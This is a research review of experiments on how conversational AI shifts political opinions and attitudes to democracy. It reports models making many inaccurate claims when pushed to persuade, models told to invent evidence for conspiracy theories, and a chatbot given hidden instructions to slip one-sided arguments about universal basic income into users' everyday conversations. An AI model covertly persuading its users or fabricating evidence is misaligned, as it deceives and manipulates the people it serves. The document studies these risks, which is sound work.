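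People also disagree about what democracy requires. One citizen may see voting restrictions as suppression, while another sees them as protection against fraud. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes a Polish choice experiment in which people with a liberal idea of democracy were much more likely to reject candidates who broke democratic norms than people who thought that whatever the majority backs is democratic. Some people in the second group probably didn't think they were giving up democracy.

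### What could change without stated support changing

At an election, the attitude that matters most may be how much weight voters give democracy compared with party and policy. Svolik notes that strong American partisans say they value democracy at least as much as moderates do, yet they are less willing to punish their own side for breaking democratic rules. A fall in stated support for democracy would therefore not reliably show that this weight had changed.

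AI could change whether voters punish a rule-breaker without arguing against democracy. In the tax example, with the candidates at 4 and 6, suppose a chatbot convinced voters that taxation matters twice as much as they had thought. Then a would be 2, and only voters between 5 and 5.5 would desert the rule-breaker, half as many as before. If the chatbot instead convinced them that the judges were so biased that ignoring them broke no rule, M would in effect be 0 and nobody would desert. In both cases, every voter could still rate the importance of democracy ten out of ten. A chatbot could also make deserting easier, for instance by showing that the other party's policies are less extreme than voters believe. Researchers who measured only stated support for democracy would miss all of these effects.

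## Persuasion experiments: how far conversational AI moves opinions, and why

A chatbot can protect a rule-breaking politician from voters only if it can change political opinions. Researchers have tested this ability on tens of thousands of people since 2024. Most of their experiments concern ordinary policies and candidates rather than democracy itself, and nearly all use the same design.

### Measuring what a conversation does

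Suppose a participant rates, from 0 to 100, how much she agrees with a proposal to raise fuel duty. A computer then randomly assigns her either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the proposal or to a control group, which chats about something unrelated or not at all. Afterwards everyone rates the proposal again, and researchers compare the groups' average final ratings.

Researchers need a control group because people also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If ratings rise from 50 to 61 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 9 points, not 11. Researchers usually also adjust for the first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

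### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 19 language models argue for 707 policy positions in conversations with British adults. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

The study included 42,357 different people, although the preprint reports 76,977 participants and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports nearly 77,000. The later version of the article explains that 76,977 is the sum of three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 people) and that many people took part in more than one. A commentary in Science, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, is closer to the truth in referring to more than 77,000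 surveys. There were over 91,000 conversations because people in the first study could have two. Repeat participation does little harm to the estimates because each study assigned people at random again.

Conversations typically lasted nine minutes, and in the average condition they moved opinions by 9.4 points. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

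Hackenburg and colleagues then asked what makes a model more persuasive. They tried two kinds of post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training on a large body of text. One trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, but this had no clear effect. The other used a second model trained to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

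This method raised the persuasiveness of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which seems to be the source of the widely quoted finding that post-training can increase persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. That figure is a best case. Across the open models, the method added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, or about a third, and across the commercial models it added only 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8. The small model's result still matters because it matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and anyone with modest equipment can run such a model without a company's safeguards.

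In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That gain is larger than the 1.6 points the researchers estimated would come from training a model with ten times as much computing power. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, or whether it was trying to affect persuasiveness.

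The researchers also tested the effect of instructions by giving the models one of eight prompts at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27 percent more. Appeals to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, were both less effective than the simple instruction.

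### Candidates in real elections

People may hold firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about fuel duty. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could shift opinions about candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 5,800 people talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the American experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Over 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

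Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Lin and colleagues note that their effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's preferred candidate shifted by around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

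Voters' familiarity with the subject may explain the difference between countries. By autumn 2024 most Americans had heard so much about Donald Trump that a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Lin and colleagues found large effects for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which fits this explanation because few voters probably had settled views on it. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and familiarity was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause.

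In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, despite instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), suspect that the cause is imbalances in what the models "know". If so, a campaign using these models could mislead voters without intending to.

### Against debaters and canvassers

People also change each other's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled people in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was human. The main experiments covered ten British policy proposals. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid to research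 them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, whereas the other rows use an average over several experiments. On this stricter comparison, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

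After eight hours of coaching, the debaters improved by about one point, which may be due to chance. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had been writing 54-word messages and taking about 95 seconds over each, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. Under the new limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, who needed both the coaching and the limits on the AI to draw level.

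The rules of the contest also favoured fast typists, because nobody could paste text and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs might do better than these debaters did. All the persuaders were also strangers to their partners, and a friend or family doctor might have an advantage over a debating champion.

In a separate experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 payment to Save the Children. They raised about 7 pence per person more than an unrelated chat did. AI raised 21 pence more. This has some value as evidence because the money was real, though giving up a few pence is very different from changing one's vote.

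Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people rated the same proposals. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI conversation held a month before an election might therefore still have a substantial effect on people when they vote, but very little of the effect would be likely to last a year without repetition.

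*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to conflict with these results. It combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 SD). But the studies' results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average describes few of them well. They used different models, subjects and formats, and seven studies are too few to tell which of these mattered. The result for the slowed-down AI suggests that format may have mattered, because comparing two messages of equal length removes the advantage that made AI superior in the 2026 contests. The meta-analysis also compares AI with people, so a result near zero is compatible with both being quite persuasive.

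### Why the number of claims matters

The three teams' results all suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying many facts, or claims that look like facts. Lin and colleagues found that their models relied on relevant evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. In the 2025 British study, prompts that led a model to make more checkable claims also tended to make it more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.77, but it was based on only eight prompts in a handful of experiments, and its 95 percent interval was 0.09 to 0.99.

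The 2026 experiments strengthen the case. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer clearly differed in how persuasive they were.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the claims themselves, because no one randomly assigned the number of claims while holding everything else constant. Slower, shorter messages also lowered people's ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how understood they felt, by between 6 and 7 points. Ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much people had learned fell further, by nearly 12 points, as we would expect if information were the main cause but not the only one.

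It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. The first two explanations are close to ordinary persuasion by reasons, but the third bypasses the listener's judgement. If the third is right, a fast chatbot that makes more claims would be more manipulative than a slow one, even if both say only true things.

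### More persuasive, less accurate

In the 2025 study, a language model with web search rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, the prompt and the training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate. That is about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation in the study.

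Falsehoods may not be what persuaded people, because a model pushed to produce more claims may run out of true ones. To test whether falsehoods persuade, the researchers told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this may have been a weak test.

People are also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

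Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested AI persuasion on claims that are probably false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking in the first three experiments rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The experiments had no control group, so the figures below are changes from before the conversation to after it. This omission is less serious because earlier experiments of this type had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

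| Model | Change in belief when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |

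The models had permission to invent evidence in every row except the third. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o had little effect on how well it promoted the theories. GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

An instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds, partly because GPT-4o failed to make the case in about 15 percent of those conversations, often by arguing the other side. When it did make the case, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect. It could mislead using only true statements, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Claude also raised belief the most while making about half as many false claims as Grok or Gemini, so persuasion does not seem to depend on making more false claims. Requiring every claim to be true would help, but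 it would not stop a model from misleading people with selected facts.

After the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Outside an experiment, people are unlikely to get such a correction within minutes. Participants were also reluctant to pass on what they had come to believe. Chatbots that argued against a theory had a large effect on the social media posts participants said they would share, while chatbots that argued for one had little effect.

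### Does it help to know the listener?

In the 2025 British study, personalisation, or fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, added little to the AI's persuasive effect. Many people have assumed that the danger lies in personalisation since the firm Cambridge Analytica was said to have targeted voters by personality in 2016. The researchers told the model the participant's opinion and her reasons for it, and also trained models with details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

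Other researchers have reported much larger gains, but they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents basic facts about the participant. GPT-4 with those facts had 81 percent higher odds of increasing agreement than a human without them. This figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much the facts contributed.

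Matz and colleagues (2024) and Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched the style of messages to people's personalities, and people found the matched messages more persuasive. But a message written for an outgoing person may persuade a shy person less than a generic message would, so comparing matched messages with mismatched ones can exaggerate the gain over a generic message. People may also call a message persuasive without changing their minds.

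Researchers who compare tailored and generic arguments from the same model tend to find little difference in how far they move opinions. In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), GPT-4's tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points and its generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which neither customised messages nor conversations did better than a single basic argument. The result for conversations conflicts with the much larger British study.

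Tailoring can help only if different arguments work best on different people. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, and argument B does the reverse. Sending everyone A moves opinion by 8 points on average, while sending each person the more effective argument moves it by 10. If A works better than B on everyone, tailoring adds nothing. The small gains from tailoring suggest that people mostly respond to the same arguments, or that a few demographic facts are not enough to predict which argument will work best on whom.

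A chatbot can also tailor its replies to what a participant writes during the conversation. If she writes that she opposes a fuel tax because she lives in the countryside, a chatbot with no background information about her can still answer that objection. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what background information adds to this tailoring, not the full effect of adapting to a person. These researchers also didn't test what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations, which is much more information than they gave it.

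### Paid attention and one-sided arguments

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take a survey, usually for money. In the 2025 British study, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. Continuing a conversation during a survey is still different from choosing to discuss politics with a chatbot in one's free time. Both of Hackenburg's teams doubt that such long exchanges are easy to produce outside a survey, and field experiments have begun to test this.

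Participants also knew what the conversation was about, because they had just rated the issue and, in the British study, explained their opinion in writing. In Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This could bias the results in either direction. A warning may put people on their guard, so arguments slipped into ordinary chatbot use may be more effective than in these experiments. But thinking about an issue beforehand may make people follow an argument more closely.

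Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that an effect which lasts for months is hard to explain this way. Their argument is fair for the 1.9 points that remained in September 2026, but it applies less to the 11 points that had disappeared.

Finally, almost all participants heard only one side. If one party's chatbot moves a voter by 10 points and the other party's moves her back by 10, her vote will not change, even though separate experiments on each chatbot would find a large effect. Costello's corrections show how quickly a second conversation can undo the first. But the effects will not cancel out if only one side can afford the better model or reach the voter. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone has equal access, a company supplying both sides could tilt the contest by deciding which positions its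 models will argue for.

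## Experiments on changing attitudes to democracy itself

A conversation that changes someone's mind about fuel duty or a presidential candidate might not change their commitment to democracy. Few researchers have tested whether AI can change that commitment. Much of the best evidence comes from experiments with videos, articles and live meetings, and nearly all of these experiments tested ways to strengthen support for democracy.

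### Twenty-five attempts to strengthen commitment

The largest of these experiments is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They invited academics and campaigners to propose short online treatments that would make Americans less hostile to the other party, less tolerant of undemocratic behaviour or less supportive of political violence. They chose 25 of the 252 proposals with the help of an expert panel, then randomly assigned 32,059 Democrats and Republicans to one of the treatments or to a control group.

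Two of their measures, both from 0 to 100, are the most relevant to democracy. "Support for undemocratic practices" is how much people agree that their own party should do things like refuse to accept the results of elections it loses. It measures tolerance of rule-breaking rather than support for democracy as a system. "Support for undemocratic candidates" is how willing people are to vote for a candidate of their own party who behaves this way. The control group averaged 26.5 on the first measure and 52.5 on the second. People were much more willing to vote for such a candidate than to endorse the candidate's actions, as we would expect from the voter's trade-off.

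Six of the 25 treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices. These four had the largest effects.

| What participants saw | Change in support for undemocratic practices (points) |
|---|---|
| Survey results showing how few of the other party's supporters favour undemocratic acts | −5.8 |
| A video of unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed | −4.7 |
| A video of Democrats and Republicans learning that the other side is less extreme than they thought | −2.2 |
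| A film of two rival candidates for governor promising to honour the election result | −2.2 |

The first treatment probably worked because people who expect the other side to cheat see little point in playing fair. If so, a chatbot that convinced people that the other party was about to rig an election might make them more tolerant of rigging by their own party, even if it never criticized democracy. Voelkel and colleagues did not test this. The effect may be limited, since people already overestimate how undemocratic their opponents are.

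The best result, 5.8 points, is about 0.25 SD, roughly the effect of a single written message from GPT-4o on policy questions in the British experiments, though the scales and countries differ. Most of the other treatments had no detectable effect on support for undemocratic practices, and four increased it. The video about democratic collapse also raised support for political violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. It included scenes from the 2021 Capitol riot, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest.

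The effects faded quickly. Two weeks later, only 7 percent of the reduction in support for undemocratic practices remained, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions remained after a month. For undemocratic candidates, 42 percent of the reduction in support remained after two weeks.

### Why reducing hostility was not enough

Voelkel's team tested 25 treatments and found only a weak link between reducing hostility towards the other party and reducing support for undemocratic practices. Hostility fell in 23 of the treatments, by up to 10.5 points, but the correlation between the two effects was only 0.25. That was about half of what academics and practitioners had forecast, since both groups expected treatments that reduced hostility to usually reduce support for undemocratic practices too. Many researchers and campaigners assume that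 people tolerate rule-breaking because they hate the other party.

With just 25 treatments, that correlation has a 95 percent range of roughly −0.16 to 0.59, so it does not prove the forecasters wrong. Individual treatments are better evidence. Participants who read that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict became 10.2 points less hostile but more supportive of undemocratic practices. Two other treatments also reduced hostility but increased support for undemocratic practices.

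Hostility toward the other party was more closely linked to voting. Treatments that reduced it also tended to reduce support for undemocratic candidates, with a correlation of 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that disliking the other party has little influence on whether people find an undemocratic act acceptable, but makes them less willing to punish it when doing so would help that party win.

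Chatbots can reduce hostility as well. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who talked with a chatbot that spoke for Republicans felt nearly 0.6 SD warmer towards them than Democrats who chatted about cats and dogs. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1, which spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot spoke for the other party but agreed with the participant, the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties was 5.3 points smaller than when it spoke for the participant's own party and agreed. This effect had disappeared a month later. Support for undemocratic practices and for violence did not change, but most people's answers were already near the bottom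 of those scales, so there was little room for a fall.

### Making the case for democracy to citizens

Politicians can also argue for democracy directly. For *Making the case for democracy*, Wuttke and Foos (2024) organised 16 online town halls in Germany between November 2020 and January 2021, when some opponents of pandemic restrictions were claiming that the country was no longer a democracy. Eight legislators from five parties each held two meetings. In one, chosen at random, a political scientist spoke for about five minutes about democracy in the pandemic, and the legislator kept returning to the subject while answering questions. The other meeting was an ordinary discussion of pandemic policy.

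The legislators were supposed to acknowledge fair criticism and not just praise the system. One legislator from a governing party rejected the claim that Germany had become a dictatorship but agreed that the government should stop acting by decree.

Immediately afterwards, people who had heard the case for democracy were 0.35 points more satisfied with democracy on a five-point scale, or 0.36 SD. But only 183 of the 529 people who registered took part and answered the survey. In Wuttke and Foos's preplanned analysis, the result missed the usual 5 percent significance threshold (p = 0.07), even with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Those who had heard the case were no more likely to sign petitions defending democracy or subscribe to a newsletter about it. A month later there was some evidence that they were more willing to accept compromise between competing interests, but the other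 effects on attitudes had not lasted.

Wuttke and Foos's main result also concerns satisfaction with democracy rather than support for it. They did ask whether democracy is better than other systems, but treated the question as secondary because so many participants already agreed that it is. They cite a less encouraging American experiment, in which recorded speeches defending democracy after the Capitol riot had no effect on Republican voters.

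### AI conversations about elections

Trust in elections differs from support for democracy, but it may matter more in a crisis. A voter who believes an election was stolen can see overturning the result as a defence of democracy.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could protect people against such beliefs. They surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Most talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and about one in nine read an article that GPT-4o had written. In the treatment group, the AI rebutted false rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral rolls. In the control group, it covered other election topics. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours.

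The control group's belief in the rumours rose by about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the treatment group's fell by 0.13. This 0.32-point difference had shrunk to 0.20 when the researchers asked again after the election. The treatment also reduced belief in the rumours it had not addressed. The article reduced belief about as much as the chatbot, although too few people read it to rule out a small difference.

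Talking with an AI raised confidence that the national vote count would be accurate by only 0.16 points, and the effect was no longer detectable after the election. By then Donald Trump had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen by about a full point relative to other voters', roughly six times the effect of the AI conversation. The small effects are unsurprising, since the AI had to stick to a script of factual corrections and participants read the opposing articles straight afterwards.

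Weakening a false belief does not always restore trust. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Trump by 7 points on a 100-point scale, but did not clearly increase trust in the official explanation. Similar conversations about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk did increase that trust. There may not yet have been a clear official explanation at the time of the first experiment.

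These experiments show that AI can strengthen beliefs that help elections work, at least briefly, but one result suggests that a well-meant conversation can also do harm. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans took part in AI dialogues meant to make them more open-minded. After some of these dialogues, participants supported democratic norms about 0.35 SD less than people who had done a task without AI. The comparison was exploratory and many participants were already near the top of the scale, so the effect is not established and needs further testing.

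### Are these attitudes hard or easy to change?

People have heard democracy praised since childhood, so a new argument about it might move them less than one about a policy they have barely considered. The small effects of AI on Americans' views of Trump and Harris are consistent with this. So are the results of an experiment that showed 5,008 people in the United States and Poland proposals to take control of election results or the media, either with or without a justification. The justifications did little to increase support. Even in Poland, where respondents had to pay attention to them, they raised support only slightly, and only among supporters of the party making the proposal.

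People may hold a belief all their lives without learning to defend it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that a short attack could considerably weaken beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. This was because people had never needed to think of a reply. To protect such beliefs, he exposed people to a weak version of the attack first, and Linegar's team used the same idea against election rumours. Support for democracy may be similarly undefended. Wuttke and Foos consider it widespread but superficial in Western societies. AI can also change attitudes that seem firmly held. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), conversations with GPT-4o increased Americans' support for transgender rights.

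The experiments on democracy can't establish which of these expectations is right, because almost all of them tested ways to strengthen support for democracy. On Voelkel's scale, the control group's average support for undemocratic practices could fall by at most 26.5 points but rise by up to 73.5. The gains from defending democracy may be small only because there was little room for improvement, so they don't show that attacks on democracy would have equally small effects.

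Each expectation may be right for a different kind of question. Most people have already decided whether they would rather live in a democracy or a dictatorship. Far fewer have thought about who should appoint judges or whether parliament should be able to overrule them, which are probably as unfamiliar to most voters as fuel duty. A chatbot would probably change more minds on the second kind of question, and elected leaders who dismantle democracy usually start by changing rules like these.

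### The missing experiment

Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asked in Scientific American how to stop people from turning existing models into "antidemocratic persuasive agents". No published experiment appears to have tested how persuasive such an agent would be.

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of four conversations with the same model. In the first, the model would argue that the government should be able to overrule the courts, and in the second, that it should not. In the third, it would argue for an ordinary policy, to show whether views on democracy move less than views on policy under the same conditions. The fourth would be about an unrelated topic. Before and after the conversation, everyone would answer questions about all these subjects and say how strongly they prefer democracy to other systems. A choice experiment would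 then test whether they had become more willing to vote for a candidate who breaks democratic rules. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later.

The experiment would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect, if answers varied as much as they did on Voelkel's scale (a standard deviation of 23). Adjusting for people's earlier answers might halve that number.

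If the chatbot succeeded, some participants would leave less committed to democracy than when they arrived. A corrective second conversation, like the one in Costello's conspiracy experiments, would work less well here. An argument against powerful courts can be honest, so there might be no false claims to correct, and the researchers would have to persuade participants to return to the view the researchers prefer. They could instead warn participants beforehand that they will hear a one-sided case, though the warning might put participants on their guard.

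Researchers could limit the harm from these experiments by choosing questions on which committed supporters of democracy disagree, such as whether a parliament may override a constitutional court, and by avoiding the months before an election. They could also withhold the most effective prompts from publication. A test in which a chatbot slipped antidemocratic arguments into people's everyday conversations with it for weeks would be much harder to justify, because participants could consent only in general terms.

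## Field experiments: AI persuasion when people are free to ignore it

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a test of this kind on a less sensitive subject, universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. They built a general-purpose chatbot that slipped arguments about UBI into people's everyday use of it, which they call stealth persuasion. In overt persuasion, by contrast, the chatbot argues its case throughout the conversation. Because participants could talk about whatever they liked, the experiment also measured how often chances to persuade them arose, which survey experiments cannot do.

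### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled (4,423 people). They spent about four weeks getting used to the chatbot, which could search the web, hold spoken conversations and take over their preferences from a chatbot they already used. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

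- 1,422 people whose chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their earlier view on UBI
- 1,106 people who used the same chatbot without those instructions
- 632 people who used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI

The hidden instructions allowed the model to add one or two sentences for or against UBI to conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the sentences fitted naturally. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

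Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it. AI companies might also want to promote UBI, since some people in the industry see it as a remedy for jobs lost to AI.

| Measure of movement towards the side argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
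|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 percent range runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069 SD, and it passes the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance. The 1-percentage-point figure could easily be due to chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of one building up.

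### Why so little got through

UBI came up in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks, two thirds of the group had not yet encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of the stealth group still finished the experiment without encountering any mention of UBI.

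Some of the mentions did not argue the intended side. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.067 SD

or 0.068 before rounding. That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Lack of exposure therefore halved the effect, and the rest of the gap, a factor of about five, has to come from something else. Part of it is surely that a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences about UBI in a stealth conversation typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one, and the earlier experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a large number of claims.

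Timing also exaggerates the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but many people in the stealth group had last heard about UBI days or weeks before the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to bring up UBI within the previous 24 hours, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, though they were not a random subgroup. We don't know how much of the 0.36 SD overt effect lasted, because the team cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the stealth effect turned out to be so small. If the overt effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British study, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is about four times the stealth effect rather than ten.

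A pilot study on the same platform suggests that hiding the instructions was not the obstacle, and that covert persuasion can work when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to an undetectable 0.03 SD by the end of the main experiment.

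Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. In their view, a company that wanted to persuade its users on a large scale would have to do it overtly, which would drive some users away and make the persuasion easier to regulate. Outsiders could also detect a change by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

The evidence that users would leave is weak. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it (about 0.1 SD each). But they trusted it as much as the others did and didn't clearly send fewer messages. Since everyone was paid to use the chatbot, the experiment couldn't show whether dissatisfied users would have left.

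### What one issue over eight weeks cannot show

Velez and colleagues expect stealth persuasion to have even less effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer. That is plausible, but they tested only UBI, and only a restrained version of stealth persuasion. A company could use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or have its chatbot draw on biased sources. It could also slant the chatbot's answers on many subjects at once, although this would give outsiders more chances to notice.

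Over the eight weeks, the average person in the stealth group had only 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued the intended side, so the experiment shows little about what fifty such conversations over several years would do. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, even though they heard the argument more than twice as often. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that many more openings would double the effect.

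It is also uncertain how far the result applies to attitudes to democracy. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent. A chatbot would probably have few natural openings to argue for weaker courts, except during a constitutional crisis or before a referendum. But in ordinary conversations about money, it would have many chances to protect a rule-breaking politician by making voters care more about his tax policy.

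### Telephone calls from an AI

Unlike a chatbot company, a political campaign can phone people rather than wait for them to raise a subject. A team led by Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, had AI callers argue politics with about 4,300 American adults and published the results in PNAS. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the survey company Verasight recruited the participants in May and June 2025. The study was therefore a survey experiment conducted by phone, not a field experiment.

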